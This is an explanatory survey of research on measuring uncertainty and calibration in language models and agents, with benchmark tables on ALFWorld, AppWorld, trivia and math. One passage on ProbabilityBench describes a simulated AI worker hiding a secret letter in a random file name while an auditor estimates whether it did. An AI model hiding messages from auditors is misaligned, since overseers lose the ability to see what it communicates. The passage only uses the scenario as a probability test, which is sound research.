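In one example, an agent had to put a saltshaker on a cabinet. Five of ten runs began by looking around, and the other five went straight to a countertop. Only 20 of the 45 pairs of runs took the same first action, so the consistency of the starting state was 0.44. All ten runs later reached a second countertop and took the same actions from there, for a consistency of 1. All ten succeeded despite the different first actions.

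Ma and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B on three benchmarks: 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation; 168 tasks in AppWorld, where agents write code to operate apps; and 200 shopping requests in WebShop. Each model attempted each task ten times at a temperature of 1, without hidden reasoning. Consistency rose with the share of successful runs for all nine combinations of model and benchmark. The rank correlation between the two, which is 1 when the orderings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.80 to 0.83 on ALFWorld, 0.57 to 0.74 on AppWorld and 0.25 to 0.40 on WebShop.

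For AUROC, a task counted as a success if at least five of its ten runs succeeded. The table averages the results over the three models.

| Measure | ALFWorld | AppWorld | WebShop | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphACM | 0.930 | 0.831 | 0.673 | 0.811 |
| Stated confidence | 0.857 | 0.797 | 0.653 | 0.769 |
| Agreement of arguments, step by step | 0.745 | 0.804 | 0.637 | 0.729 |
| Overlap in the set of action types | 0.727 | 0.812 | 0.500 | 0.680 |
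| Similarity of action order | 0.657 | 0.817 | 0.548 | 0.674 |
| Similarity of action frequencies | 0.598 | 0.758 | 0.605 | 0.654 |
| Number of distinct action sequences | 0.754 | 0.504 | 0.637 | 0.632 |

GraphACM ranked first or tied for first in six of the nine combinations and second in the other three. Entropy over identical action sequences had the same averages as counting distinct sequences.

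The baselines' results probably vary so much because each baseline ignores different information about the runs. Counting distinct sequences treats two runs as different if one contains a single extra action. AppWorld runs averaged 16 to 28 steps, and the models used 173 to 227 different functions, so nearly every run was probably unique, whether it succeeded or failed. In WebShop, almost every run searches, clicks on a product, selects options and buys. Successful and failed runs therefore use the same types of action, so the overlap measure can't separate them.

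Measures that exclude an action's arguments work less well on ALFWorld, where "go to" makes up 41% to 60% of steps and only the argument gives the destination. In AppWorld, function names distinguish most actions. GraphACM's average fell from 0.811 to 0.794 without arguments, with most of the drop on ALFWorld.

Run length may explain part of GraphACM's success at predicting failure. On ALFWorld, failed tasks took 46 to 48 steps on average and successful ones 15 to 23, with a limit of 50. An agent's consistency score drops when it enters states no other run reaches or keeps returning to the same state. A step count alone might predict failure well too, but Ma and colleagues didn't include one as a baseline.

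In a study by Lin, Lan and colleagues, the total number of steps an agent took predicted its success better than the agent's own estimates did, with an AUROC of 0.645 compared with 0.591. The agent answered 300 questions by searching for documents, and it succeeded in 77% of runs that ended after three steps but only 13% of those that reached the six-step limit. However, a system can't know the total while the agent is still working, and the number of steps taken so far gave an AUROC of only 0.562.

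GraphACM also requires a rule for which states match in each environment, and the agent must attempt the task ten times before GraphACM can produce a score. Repeating a task is practical in a simulation but not when each attempt sends an email or places an order.

### Predicting the outcome of one run

In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) compared three kinds of measure for predicting whether a particular run would succeed: token probabilities, the model's assessment of its completed run, and agreement with three additional runs. They tested five models on four sets of agent tasks involving tool use. Three of the sets simulate customer service for retail, airline and telecom companies.

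Token probabilities did not reliably predict success. A run has many turns, and the score can be taken from the first, the last, the least certain or an average of them all. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, averaging sequence probability over turns gave an AUROC of 0.73, but using only the first turn gave 0.23. Across all versions, 91 of 240 results were below 0.5, which is worse than chance. No rule worked in every case, so a developer would have to choose one using labelled runs from the same model and task.

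The other approaches did better on average but also failed in some settings. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 on general tool-use tasks, but only 0.23 to 0.66 on airline tasks. Asking another model whether two runs reached the same outcome gave an AUROC of 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B on airline tasks, but only 0.34 for GPT-4o-mini on telecom tasks. The agent succeeded on only 11% of those telecom runs, so most comparisons were between two failures. Many of these differences are uncertain because the airline set has only 50 tasks and some models rarely succeeded or rarely failed.

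Bouchard and Chauhan also tested a form of repetition that takes less compute, using airline tasks. They kept the conversation fixed and resampled only GPT-4o-mini's next action, but the AUROC was at most 0.588. Complete runs are probably more informative because they include the consequences of each choice.

Models were poor at judging their own work on harder programming tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which requires changes to several files in real software projects. A second agent using the same model then reviewed each finished change without running tests and estimated the chance that it was correct. Their estimates had an AUROC of 0.58 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.55 for Claude.

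Estimates made from the task description and existing code, before the work began, did slightly better, with AUROCs of 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change makes the reviewer more confident. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs raised the AUROC to 0.64 for Claude and 0.57 for Gemini but lowered it to 0.55 for GPT. With 100 tasks, the margins of error are about ±0.12, so none of these differences is statistically significant.

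## Why can a model be consistent and wrong, or varied and right?

Uncertainty predicts success when a model's answers vary on questions it gets wrong and agree on questions it gets right. This pattern fails in three situations. A model may give the same wrong answer every time, so it fails with low uncertainty. If a question has many good answers, the model may give a different one each time, so it succeeds with high uncertainty. If a question is ambiguous, the model may interpret it the same way every time and answer consistently when it should have asked what the user meant.

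### Errors that a model repeats

In the experiment by Arana and colleagues, 40 of 101 errors came from prompts on which all five answers agreed. Some repeated errors probably come from false information in the training text, but models also repeat errors on questions they can answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) collected factual questions that a model consistently got right. They then put the same questions in a message from a child who needs help with a school project or a story about two students taking a test, and kept those the model now got wrong.

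Many of these wrong answers looked certain. Simhi and colleagues measured certainty by the probability of the first token, its lead over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy. Even at the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, 10% to 40% of the wrong answers counted as certain. About 20% of the errors of Mistral-7B, a base model, had a first-token probability of 0.5 or more, while about 20% of the post-trained version's errors had a probability of 0.9 or more.

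These errors overlapped between settings more than chance would explain. On one trivia set, 27% of the questions that Llama got wrong with high token probability in at least one setting were ones it got wrong that way in both, compared with 4% for random selections of its errors. A developer might catch some of these errors by asking the question in several ways, since the model can answer the plain version. That wouldn't catch a false claim that the model repeats however the question is worded.

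### One question in three versions

*Why Don't You Know?* compares lack of knowledge with the other two situations using 539 questions, each in three versions. GPT-5 drafted the versions, and people accepted, edited or rejected every one. The first version has a single correct answer. The second accepts any of several answers, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third is ambiguous because it removes a necessary detail from the single-answer version. For example, a question about the first club to win three named football tournaments becomes one about the first club to win "those tournaments". A response to an ambiguous question counts as a success only if the model asks for clarification, points out the ambiguity or declines to answer.

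The study tested 16 measures on GPT-4.1 and four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The table gives the PRR of five measures, averaged over the models. Semantic density measures how much of the samples' probability belongs to samples close in meaning to the model's main answer. Stated confidence is the model's estimate, given in response to a second prompt, of how likely its answer is to be correct.

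| Measure | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous | All three versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 | 0.401 |
| Sequence entropy | 0.587 | 0.425 | 0.439 | 0.426 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

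All 16 measures did best on questions with one right answer. Semantic density and stated confidence scored highest on those questions, but they also dropped the most when several answers were right. The PRR of stated confidence fell from 0.855 to 0.295 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.764 to 0.076 for Llama-3.3-70B. The GPT-4.1 figures are rough because the model got only 28 of the single-answer questions wrong.

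When there were several right answers, 4 of the 16 measures improved slightly instead of dropping for Llama-3.1-8B, and 7 did for Qwen2.5-14B. One possible reason is that a small model has learned only one of the valid answers and gives it every time, while a larger model has learned several and switches between them.

The same pattern appeared in a smaller test on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, which return no token probabilities to the researchers. For GPT-5.4, the eigenvalue sum had a PRR of 0.729 on questions with one right answer, 0.405 on questions with several, and 0.445 when ambiguous questions were mixed in. For GPT-5.6, the figures were 0.506, 0.314 and 0.304.

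### Why variety raises uncertainty and ambiguity lowers it

Suppose we ask a model to name a desert animal, and it divides its probability evenly among five correct ones. Each answer has a probability of 0.2 and a negative log probability of 1.61 nats, and the semantic entropy is also 1.61. A model that guesses evenly among five cities when only one is right gets the same scores. Measures that compare samples have the same problem, because the five correct answers differ in meaning. Combining the two kinds of measure doesn't help, since both are too high on the animal question for the same reason.

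Ambiguity has the opposite effect, because once a model settles on one interpretation, it gives its tokens high probability and its samples agree. Three of the five models never asked for clarification. Qwen2.5-14B asked 4 times in 539, and Llama-3.1-8B asked 19 times. The prompt probably discouraged them from asking, because it told them to provide only the answer.

Uncertainty was lower for ambiguous questions than for wrong answers, but it didn't disappear. In the mixed set, ambiguous questions made up 95% of GPT-4.1's failures, and sequence probability still had an AUROC of 0.729. Ambiguous questions must therefore have had higher uncertainty than correctly answered ones in most comparisons. On average, 13 of the 16 measures lost more PRR from questions with several right answers than from ambiguous ones. *MAQA* (2024), from which the study adapted its multi-answer questions, also reports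 a larger drop in AUROC for questions with several answers than for ambiguous ones.

### What a model's spread can't reveal

A better formula cannot solve the problem of multiple answers if it uses only the spread of one model's answers. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove this by comparing the model's distribution over meanings, *p*, with the true distribution of valid answers, *p*\*. If a question has one correct answer, *p*\* gives it a probability of 1. If it has several, *p*\* divides the probability among them. The model's total uncertainty then has two parts:

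$$-\sum_i p^*_i \log p_i = \underbrace{-\sum_i p^*_i \log p^*_i}_{\text{ambiguity}} + \underbrace{\sum_i p^*_i \log \frac{p^*_i}{p_i}}_{\text{ignorance}}$$

Ambiguity here is the entropy of the true distribution of answers, a property of the question. Ignorance is how far the model's distribution is from the true one.

When a question has one correct answer, ambiguity is zero and ignorance is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives that answer. High entropy then guarantees ignorance. If a model gives three meanings a probability of 1/3 each, the correct answer has a probability of at most 1/3, so ignorance is at least 1.10 nats.

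Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee, which depends on how good the model is overall. Suppose a model's ignorance averages 0.6 nats and, on half of all questions, it puts at least 95% of its probability on one meaning. When that meaning is wrong, the correct one has at most 5%, so the model's ignorance on that question is at least 3.0 nats. An average of 0.6 nats therefore allows such errors on at most 0.6/3.0, or 20%, of all questions. Since the model is this confident on only half of the questions, up to 40% of its confident answers could still be wrong. The proof explains why low uncertainty usually goes with success on trivia, but it doesn't rule out the repeated errors that Simhi and colleagues found.

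Neither guarantee holds when several answers are valid. Suppose a model is asked for a type 2 diabetes medication and gives metformin, sulfonylureas and DPP-4 inhibitors a probability of 1/3 each. The model's ignorance is zero if all three are equally valid, but 1.10 nats if only one is. The model's distribution is the same in both cases, so any score calculated from it is too. Tomov and colleagues prove that every distribution has this problem. Their proof doesn't apply to methods that use other information, such as the wording of the question or labelled examples.

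To test the theory, they estimated the true answer distributions for about 3,000 questions from how often Wikipedia supports each answer. Asked for one essential component of the fire triangle, a model should answer "heat" 35% of the time, "fuel" 36% and "oxygen" 29%. They then measured how often a higher uncertainty score went with greater ignorance, where 0.5 is chance. Across six models, semantic entropy scored 0.73 to 0.91 on single-answer trivia, but 0.57 to 0.67 and 0.52 to 0.59 on two sets of questions with several answers.

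These results are not directly comparable to the PRR figures above, because a model can count as ignorant and still succeed. A model that always answers "heat" succeeds every time, but it counts as highly ignorant because it never mentions fuel or oxygen. How often Wikipedia mentions a fact is also a questionable standard for how often a model should give it as an answer. The matched questions are better evidence of how well the measures predict whether a response is acceptable. On those questions, the measures got worse but stayed useful.

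### Do the measures only cluster a model's own answers?

Chen and colleagues object more broadly that these measures are forms of clustering. Clustering algorithms group data without being told the right groups, so the measures show how closely a model's answers fit together without checking them against the facts. They extend the argument to P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true. When they plotted a model's internal states, answers with high and low P(True) formed separate groups.

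If the measures all detected the same uncertainty, they would flag the same questions. The table adds P(True) and longer lists of uncertain questions to the earlier comparison of semantic entropy and the eigenvalue sum. Each figure is the share of listed questions that appear on both lists, and the last row is the share expected if the lists were unrelated.

| Pair of measures | Top 10% | Top 20% | Top 30% |
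|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy and eigenvalue sum | 0.134 | 0.166 | 0.266 |
| Semantic entropy and P(True) | 0.080 | 0.159 | 0.229 |
| Eigenvalue sum and P(True) | 0.224 | 0.319 | 0.404 |
| Expected by chance | 0.053 | 0.111 | 0.176 |

If semantic entropy and P(True) each flagged 30 of 100 questions, they would have about 11 in common, compared with 9 by chance. This low agreement is a good reason not to treat any one score as the model's uncertainty. Both measures could still predict errors, since each could detect different ones.

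The clustering description also fits P(True) poorly. P(True) scores a single answer without comparing samples. Also, almost any score would divide internal states into high and low regions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that P(True) works differently from the other two.

Defenders of the measures can point to AUROCs around 0.8 on trivia as evidence that agreement among answers predicts correctness well enough. Chen and colleagues object that easy questions hide the most dangerous errors when methods are scored by AUROC. Defenders can also argue that a measure should reflect what the model believes, even if the belief is false. Chen and colleagues accept that this is useful for research but argue that a safeguard has to separate right answers from wrong ones. That is a fair standard for deployment, and meeting it requires information from outside the model's own samples. Chen and colleagues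 exempt two kinds of method that provide this information from their criticism. They recommend training a classifier on labelled answers, and they consider comparing independently trained models too expensive for most developers.

### Comparing different models

Developers can avoid the expense of training several models by using ones that already exist. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compare a model's responses with those of similar models from other companies. If *s* is the average similarity among the model's own responses and *c* is their average similarity to the other models' responses, total uncertainty is

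$$TU = (1 - s) + (s - c) = 1 - c$$

The first term measures how much the model's answers differ from each other, and the second measures how much more they differ from the other models' answers. If a model always gives the same wrong answer, *s* is 1 and the first term is 0. If the other models' answers have an average similarity of 0.3 to that answer, total uncertainty is 0.7. Since *s* cancels out when the terms are added, total uncertainty is the average distance between the model's answers and the other models' answers.

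Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. They compared two responses from each model with ten responses from a single model, so both methods used ten samples. Total uncertainty had a higher average AUROC on every task, with gains of 0.15 on HotpotQA, 0.14 on CoQA and 0.13 on German–English translation. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The method also works on the consistent errors it was designed for, since among the 5% of responses with the least self-disagreement, wrong answers disagreed significantly more with other models' answers than correct ones did.

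Measuring disagreement between models helps much less when a question has several good answers. Gains were small on grade-school math, questions about scientific papers and TruthfulQA, and disagreement predicted the quality of news summaries poorly. Tomov and colleagues show why with an example of three models, each certain of a different answer. The models disagree as much as possible, but if all three answers are equally valid, together they describe the truth perfectly. In their experiments, a related measure of disagreement among three models scored 0.85 to 0.87 on trivia and 0.50 to 0.51 on one set of questions with several answers.

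The method also can't detect an error that all the models share, which is a real risk if they learned the same misconception from similar training text. MIT's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* reports that total uncertainty often needed fewer queries than self-consistency. The main difficulty is therefore getting access to several models of similar ability and running or paying for them.

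### Training a predictor on labelled answers

A supervised predictor learns from answers that people or programs have already marked as right or wrong. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) trained small neural networks to predict errors from either one uncertainty score or six. For Qwen3-14B on AmbigQA, which contains many ambiguous questions, the predictor had a PRR of 0.421 with semantic entropy alone, 0.538 with the best single score and 0.555 with all six. On TriviaQA, the figures were 0.641, 0.754 and 0.787.

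Labels let a developer combine uncertainty scores without choosing a formula by hand, but the gain over the best single score was only 0.02 to 0.03. A predictor that uses only these scores can't distinguish a repeated error from a repeated correct answer if all their scores are the same.

Some predictors instead use the model's internal states, which may contain more information. Tomov and colleagues trained two kinds of predictor on those states to predict ignorance. The predictors scored 0.65 to 0.80 on trivia but only 0.56 to 0.65 on questions with several answers. Such predictors require access to the model's internals, which commercial interfaces don't provide.

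The other main drawback is the need for labels. Staliūnaitė and colleagues had about 10,000 training questions from AmbigQA and 62,000 from TriviaQA. They also chose their networks' settings using the same questions they report these results on, so the scores may be somewhat too high.

### Detecting ambiguity first

If high uncertainty means different things for clear and ambiguous questions, a system could identify the ambiguous ones first. Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained an error predictor for clear questions, another for ambiguous questions, and a detector that estimates the probability *a* that a question is ambiguous. The final prediction is a weighted average of the two predictors' outputs, with weight 1 − *a* on the first and *a* on the second.

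The question "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" has two acceptable answers, 256 (the total) and 21 (the number before the difficulty stops rising). The model's answer was acceptable, but a predictor based on semantic entropy alone put its chance of being wrong at 74%. A related version that adjusts the prediction for ambiguity put that chance at almost zero.

The table shows the PRR for Qwen3-14B with no ambiguity information, with the detector's estimate, and with the dataset's own ambiguity labels. Iterative prompting measures how much a model's answers depend on answers it has already seen.

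| Question set and scores used | No ambiguity information | Detector's estimate | Dataset's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| AmbigQA, all six scores | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| TriviaQA, iterative prompting | 0.204 | 0.568 | 0.196 |
| TriviaQA, all six scores | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |

The detector's estimates often helped more than the labels, which is odd because the detector was weak, with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.73 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label. The results for iterative prompting suggest another explanation, because the labels didn't help there at all, while the detector's estimate nearly tripled the PRR. The detector is trained on uncertainty scores, so it probably passes on information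 about errors that has little to do with ambiguity. With all six scores available, knowing which questions were ambiguous added at most 0.02. The method also needs training questions labelled for ambiguity as well as answers labelled for correctness.

Another approach needs no training. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) use a second model to classify whether ten responses differ because the question is unclear, because knowledge is missing, or both. When asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, a model sometimes named Robert Borden, who served until July, and sometimes Arthur Meighen, who took over. The responses mention these dates, so the second model can identify the unclear question as the cause.

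Nan and colleagues checked the labels by clarifying each question and measuring how far the entropy fell. On AmbigQA with Llama3-8B, it fell by 37% for questions labelled ambiguous and 24% for those labelled as knowledge gaps. With GPT-3.5 on a set of elementary science questions, the figures were closer, at 28% and 24%, so the labels are a rough guide. Identifying missing knowledge can still be useful. GPT-4o's accuracy on uncertain physics questions rose from 30% to 72% when the second model identified the missing fact and a web search supplied it.

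This diagnosis takes ten responses and up to two further model calls per question, before any search. It also applies only to questions with high entropy. If the model had named Borden all ten times, the entropy would have been zero and the question would not have gone to the second model.

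## Can an uncertainty score be read as a probability of success?

To read a score as a probability of success, a developer needs evidence that answers with a score of 0.8 succeed about 80% of the time. AUROC can't provide that evidence because it depends only on the order of the scores. Scores between 0 and 1, such as the share of samples in the largest group or a percentage the model states, may still be far from the true success rate. A semantic entropy of 0.80 nats isn't a probability of success, and no fixed formula converts it into one.

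### Measuring calibration

Wang and Zhang state the condition formally. If *C* is the confidence in an answer, the score is calibrated when

$$P(\text{success} \mid C = q) = q$$

for every value *q*. Few answers have exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort them into ranges, or bins, and compare the average confidence in each bin with its success rate. A reliability diagram plots the success rate against the confidence. A calibrated score follows the diagonal, and an overconfident one falls below it.

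Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers:

$$ECE = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b\right|$$

Here *n*_b is the number of answers in bin *b*, *n* is the total, and the two averages are the bin's confidence and its success rate. Suppose a model gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.9 and 70 are correct, then gives another 100 a confidence of 0.6 and 55 are correct. The gaps are 0.20 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125.

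The ECE depends on how the answers are grouped into bins. If 80 of the second hundred were correct, the model would be overconfident by 0.2 in one bin and underconfident by 0.2 in the other, for an ECE of 0.2. With a single bin for all 200 answers, the average confidence and the success rate would both be 0.75, and the ECE would be 0. Small samples tend to raise the ECE. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.5, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.04 between confidence and success rate.

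The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the confidence in an answer and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. In the original example, each correct answer at 0.9 adds 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.81. The average over all 200 answers is 0.25, the same as if every answer had a confidence of 0.5. The Brier score doesn't measure calibration alone, because a low score also requires good ranking.

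### Good ranking with bad calibration, and the reverse

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to solve, and give a probability for each. After they removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The probabilities averaged 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions, but the model solved 9. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513.

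The model ranked the problems better than it estimated its chances of solving them. It solved 3 of the 8 problems it had rated between 0.80 and 0.89, but only 2 of the 42 it had rated below 0.60, and the AUROC was 0.714. The evidence of good ranking is weak because, with only nine successes, the AUROC has a margin of error of about ±0.20. The overconfidence is clear, though it was probably made worse by the model choosing these problems for their high estimated chances.

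A confidence score can be well calibrated but still poor at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) asked models to state their confidence, then adjusted the numbers using labelled answers. The adjusted confidence had an ECE of only 0.009 but an AUROC of 0.644. Pinocchio, a separate model trained to predict whether an answer is correct, had a worse ECE of 0.107 but a better AUROC of 0.863 and a better Brier score (0.164 compared with 0.231). Pinocchio is the better starting point because a developer can correct badly scaled probabilities with labelled answers, but rescaling can't improve a weak ranking much.

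### Base models are calibrated over meanings

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, ran more than 650 experiments to test whether the share of samples with the most common meaning can serve as a probability without any adjustment. For each question, they put five example answers in the prompt and drew 50 responses at a temperature of 1. A program extracted the final answer from most math responses. For the other questions, a language model extracted short answers and judged which ones matched. If 35 of 50 responses meant "Paris", the prediction was Paris with a confidence of 0.7. The prediction counted as a success if it matched the reference answer.

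The models came from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families and had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They answered grade-school math problems (GSM8K), math problems mostly at competition level (OpenMathInstruct-2), trivia (TriviaQA) and factual questions chosen to be hard (SimpleQA). The prompts asked for a word or phrase, a full sentence or, for math, step-by-step reasoning. The study used a version of ECE that smooths over nearby confidence values instead of using bins.

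Base models that answered directly were well calibrated in nearly every experiment, whether they answered with a phrase or a sentence. This included models with 1 billion parameters or fewer, and more accurate base models were no better calibrated. A small model can therefore be wrong often and still have confidence that matches its success rate.

Post-trained models were often miscalibrated and usually overconfident. The base version of Mistral-7B and a version fine-tuned to imitate example responses were both fairly well calibrated. But a version that also went through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two responses, was clearly miscalibrated. Developers of commercial assistants also use reward or preference training, so they can't assume that the result for base models applies to their products.

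Step-by-step reasoning also made models miscalibrated on math, but it made base models underconfident. Suppose 30 of 50 reasoning chains reach the right answer and the other 20 each make a different mistake. The most common answer is right, but its confidence is only 0.6. If this happens on almost every problem, the success rate is near 100% while the average confidence is 60%. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder math set.

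These results also depend on the sampling temperature, since lowering it raises the share of samples that give the most common answer without making that answer more likely to be correct.

### Why would training on tokens calibrate answers?

A base model's training loss is the negative log probability it gives to the text that actually comes next. Suppose that on many questions the model gives its favourite meaning a probability of 0.7, but that meaning is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower the 0.7 to 0.6 and scale up its other answers to match. The average loss per question would fall by

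$$0.6\log\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4\log\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.023 \text{ nats}$$

If training finds every easy gain of this kind, the resulting model is calibrated.

The adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict the meaning of its answer before writing it, because it has to shift probability from the first token onward. A model can plausibly do this when asked for the capital of France. On a long math problem, it usually can't predict its final answer until it has done the reasoning, so the adjustment is much harder to learn. The argument also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which minimises a different loss and can favour always giving the best guess.

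Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment lowers its loss. They assume, without proving it, that training leaves no easy way to lower the loss, and earlier work supports only a weaker version of this assumption. They also prove that if the model can predict the meaning of its answer at each point in the text, a small addition to the network could compute the adjusted probabilities. This doesn't show that training would find the adjustment.

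To test the whole argument, they trained small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of each model's own final answers on GSM8K in all three response styles. Where the predictions were accurate, the model was well calibrated. The inaccurate predictions came from step-by-step reasoning and from the smallest model when it answered in sentences. This pattern fits the argument, but it comes from only 15 cases in one model family.

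The theory applies only to questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on the common misconceptions in TruthfulQA. A model that has learned a misconception can repeat it in all 50 samples, which gives it a confidence of 1.

### Asking the model how confident it is

A developer can also ask the model how confident it is, which requires no access to token probabilities. The model may answer in words instead of a number, and Wang and Zhang describe methods that convert phrases such as "I am not very sure" into numbers, for example 0.3.

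P(True), which the model gives when asked whether its answer is correct, comes from token probabilities instead:

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p(\text{"True"})}{p(\text{"True"}) + p(\text{"False"})}$$

If the two tokens have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.15, P(True) is 0.80.

Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) compared P(True) with scores based on the original response in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*. The table shows the ECE on GSM8K and on GSMHard, a harder set of math problems. "Whole response" is the geometric mean of all the token probabilities, which equals 1 divided by the usual perplexity. "Answer only" is the same mean over the final answer's tokens.

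| Model and question set | Success rate | Whole response | Answer only | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.824 | 0.117 | 0.165 | 0.097 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | 0.350 | 0.320 | 0.615 | 0.333 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, GSM8K | 0.650 | 0.219 | 0.302 | 0.315 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, GSMHard | 0.320 | 0.556 | 0.631 | 0.634 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 0.958 | 0.018 | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSMHard | 0.810 | 0.128 | 0.190 | 0.183 |

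The low errors for Qwen3-8B are misleading. Its answer-only ECE equals its failure rate on both sets, as it would if every answer had a confidence of 1. By the time the model writes its final answer, its reasoning has pushed the probability of that answer close to 1, whether or not the reasoning is right. Scoring the whole response gives a lower ECE because token probabilities tend to be slightly lower in reasoning that ends in a wrong answer.

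Stated confidence varies widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tested 15 commercial models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some questions needed spatial reasoning or precise arithmetic. Others asked for a particular word in a famous book or for facts the model couldn't know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875.

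Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score at 0.103, close to the 0.105 of one human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random baseline, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last at 0.367. Almost all the percentages it gave were either near 25% or between 80% and 100%. Even Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident on all four kinds of question, so its percentages weren't exact.

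Other studies found worse calibration. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that post-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are correct. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models had to identify a teenager's writing, and for five of them, stated confidence had no useful relationship to correctness. The task is narrow, but the result shows that good calibration on ordinary questions may not extend to unusual ones.

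### Testing against known probabilities

Most test questions have one recorded outcome. If a model gives a company a 20% chance of default and the company defaults, that outcome doesn't show whether 20% was right. In *ProbabilityBench* (October 2026), Dai, Tang and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating cases whose true probabilities they could calculate. The cases cover peer review, company defaults and a covert-message task.

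In the covert-message task, a simulated AI worker has a secret letter and creates a random 16-letter file name. Half the time it also writes the secret letter at a fixed position in the name. An auditor sees the file name and a range of *m* letters that contains the secret. If the worker wrote the secret, the letter at that position is always in the range. If it didn't, the letter falls in the range by chance with probability *m*/26. When the letter is in the range, the probability that the worker wrote the secret is therefore

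$$\frac{1}{1 + m/26} = \frac{26}{26+m}$$

For a range of eight letters, this is 0.765. Models see written descriptions of example cases with their outcomes, but not the rule, and have to estimate the probability for a new case.

Dai and colleagues score each estimate by its KL divergence from the true probability, the same formula used earlier for ignorance when a question has several valid answers. A perfect estimate scores 0, and an estimate of 0.95 scores 0.20 nats when the true probability is 0.765. They tested eight generative language models and eight decision models, which directly return a probability for a yes-or-no question. With 25 examples, GPT-5.6 Terra had the best average score in peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the best in the other two tasks.

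More evidence didn't always help. In peer review, raising the number of examples from 0 to 50 improved the average score of Jev, a decision model, from 0.248 to 0.203 (lower is better). GPT-5.6 Luna's average worsened from 0.199 to 0.411, although its results varied considerably between runs. With 50 examples, Luna did worse than a forecast that always reports the overall acceptance rate of 24.1%, which would score about 0.36. Such a forecast is perfectly calibrated but gives an author no information about a particular paper.

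ProbabilityBench shows how unreliable calibration tests on small samples can be. Dai and colleagues also estimated multicalibration error, which measures the largest calibration gap within any subgroup. Even the true probabilities appeared to have some error at every sample size they tried. The benchmark tests probabilities of outside events, so it doesn't show how well a model can judge its own answers.

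### Turning entropy into a probability

To convert an entropy into a probability, a developer collects answers, labels each as a success or failure, and fits a curve from the score to the success rate. The procedure is called recalibration, and it works for any score, including stated confidence. Logistic fitting, or Platt scaling, uses the curve

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + bH)}}$$

where *H* is the entropy and a program chooses *a* and *b* to make the observed labels as likely as possible. If the result is *a* = 2 and *b* = −2.5, an entropy of 0 becomes a success probability of 0.88, 0.33 nats becomes 0.76, and 0.80 nats becomes 0.50.

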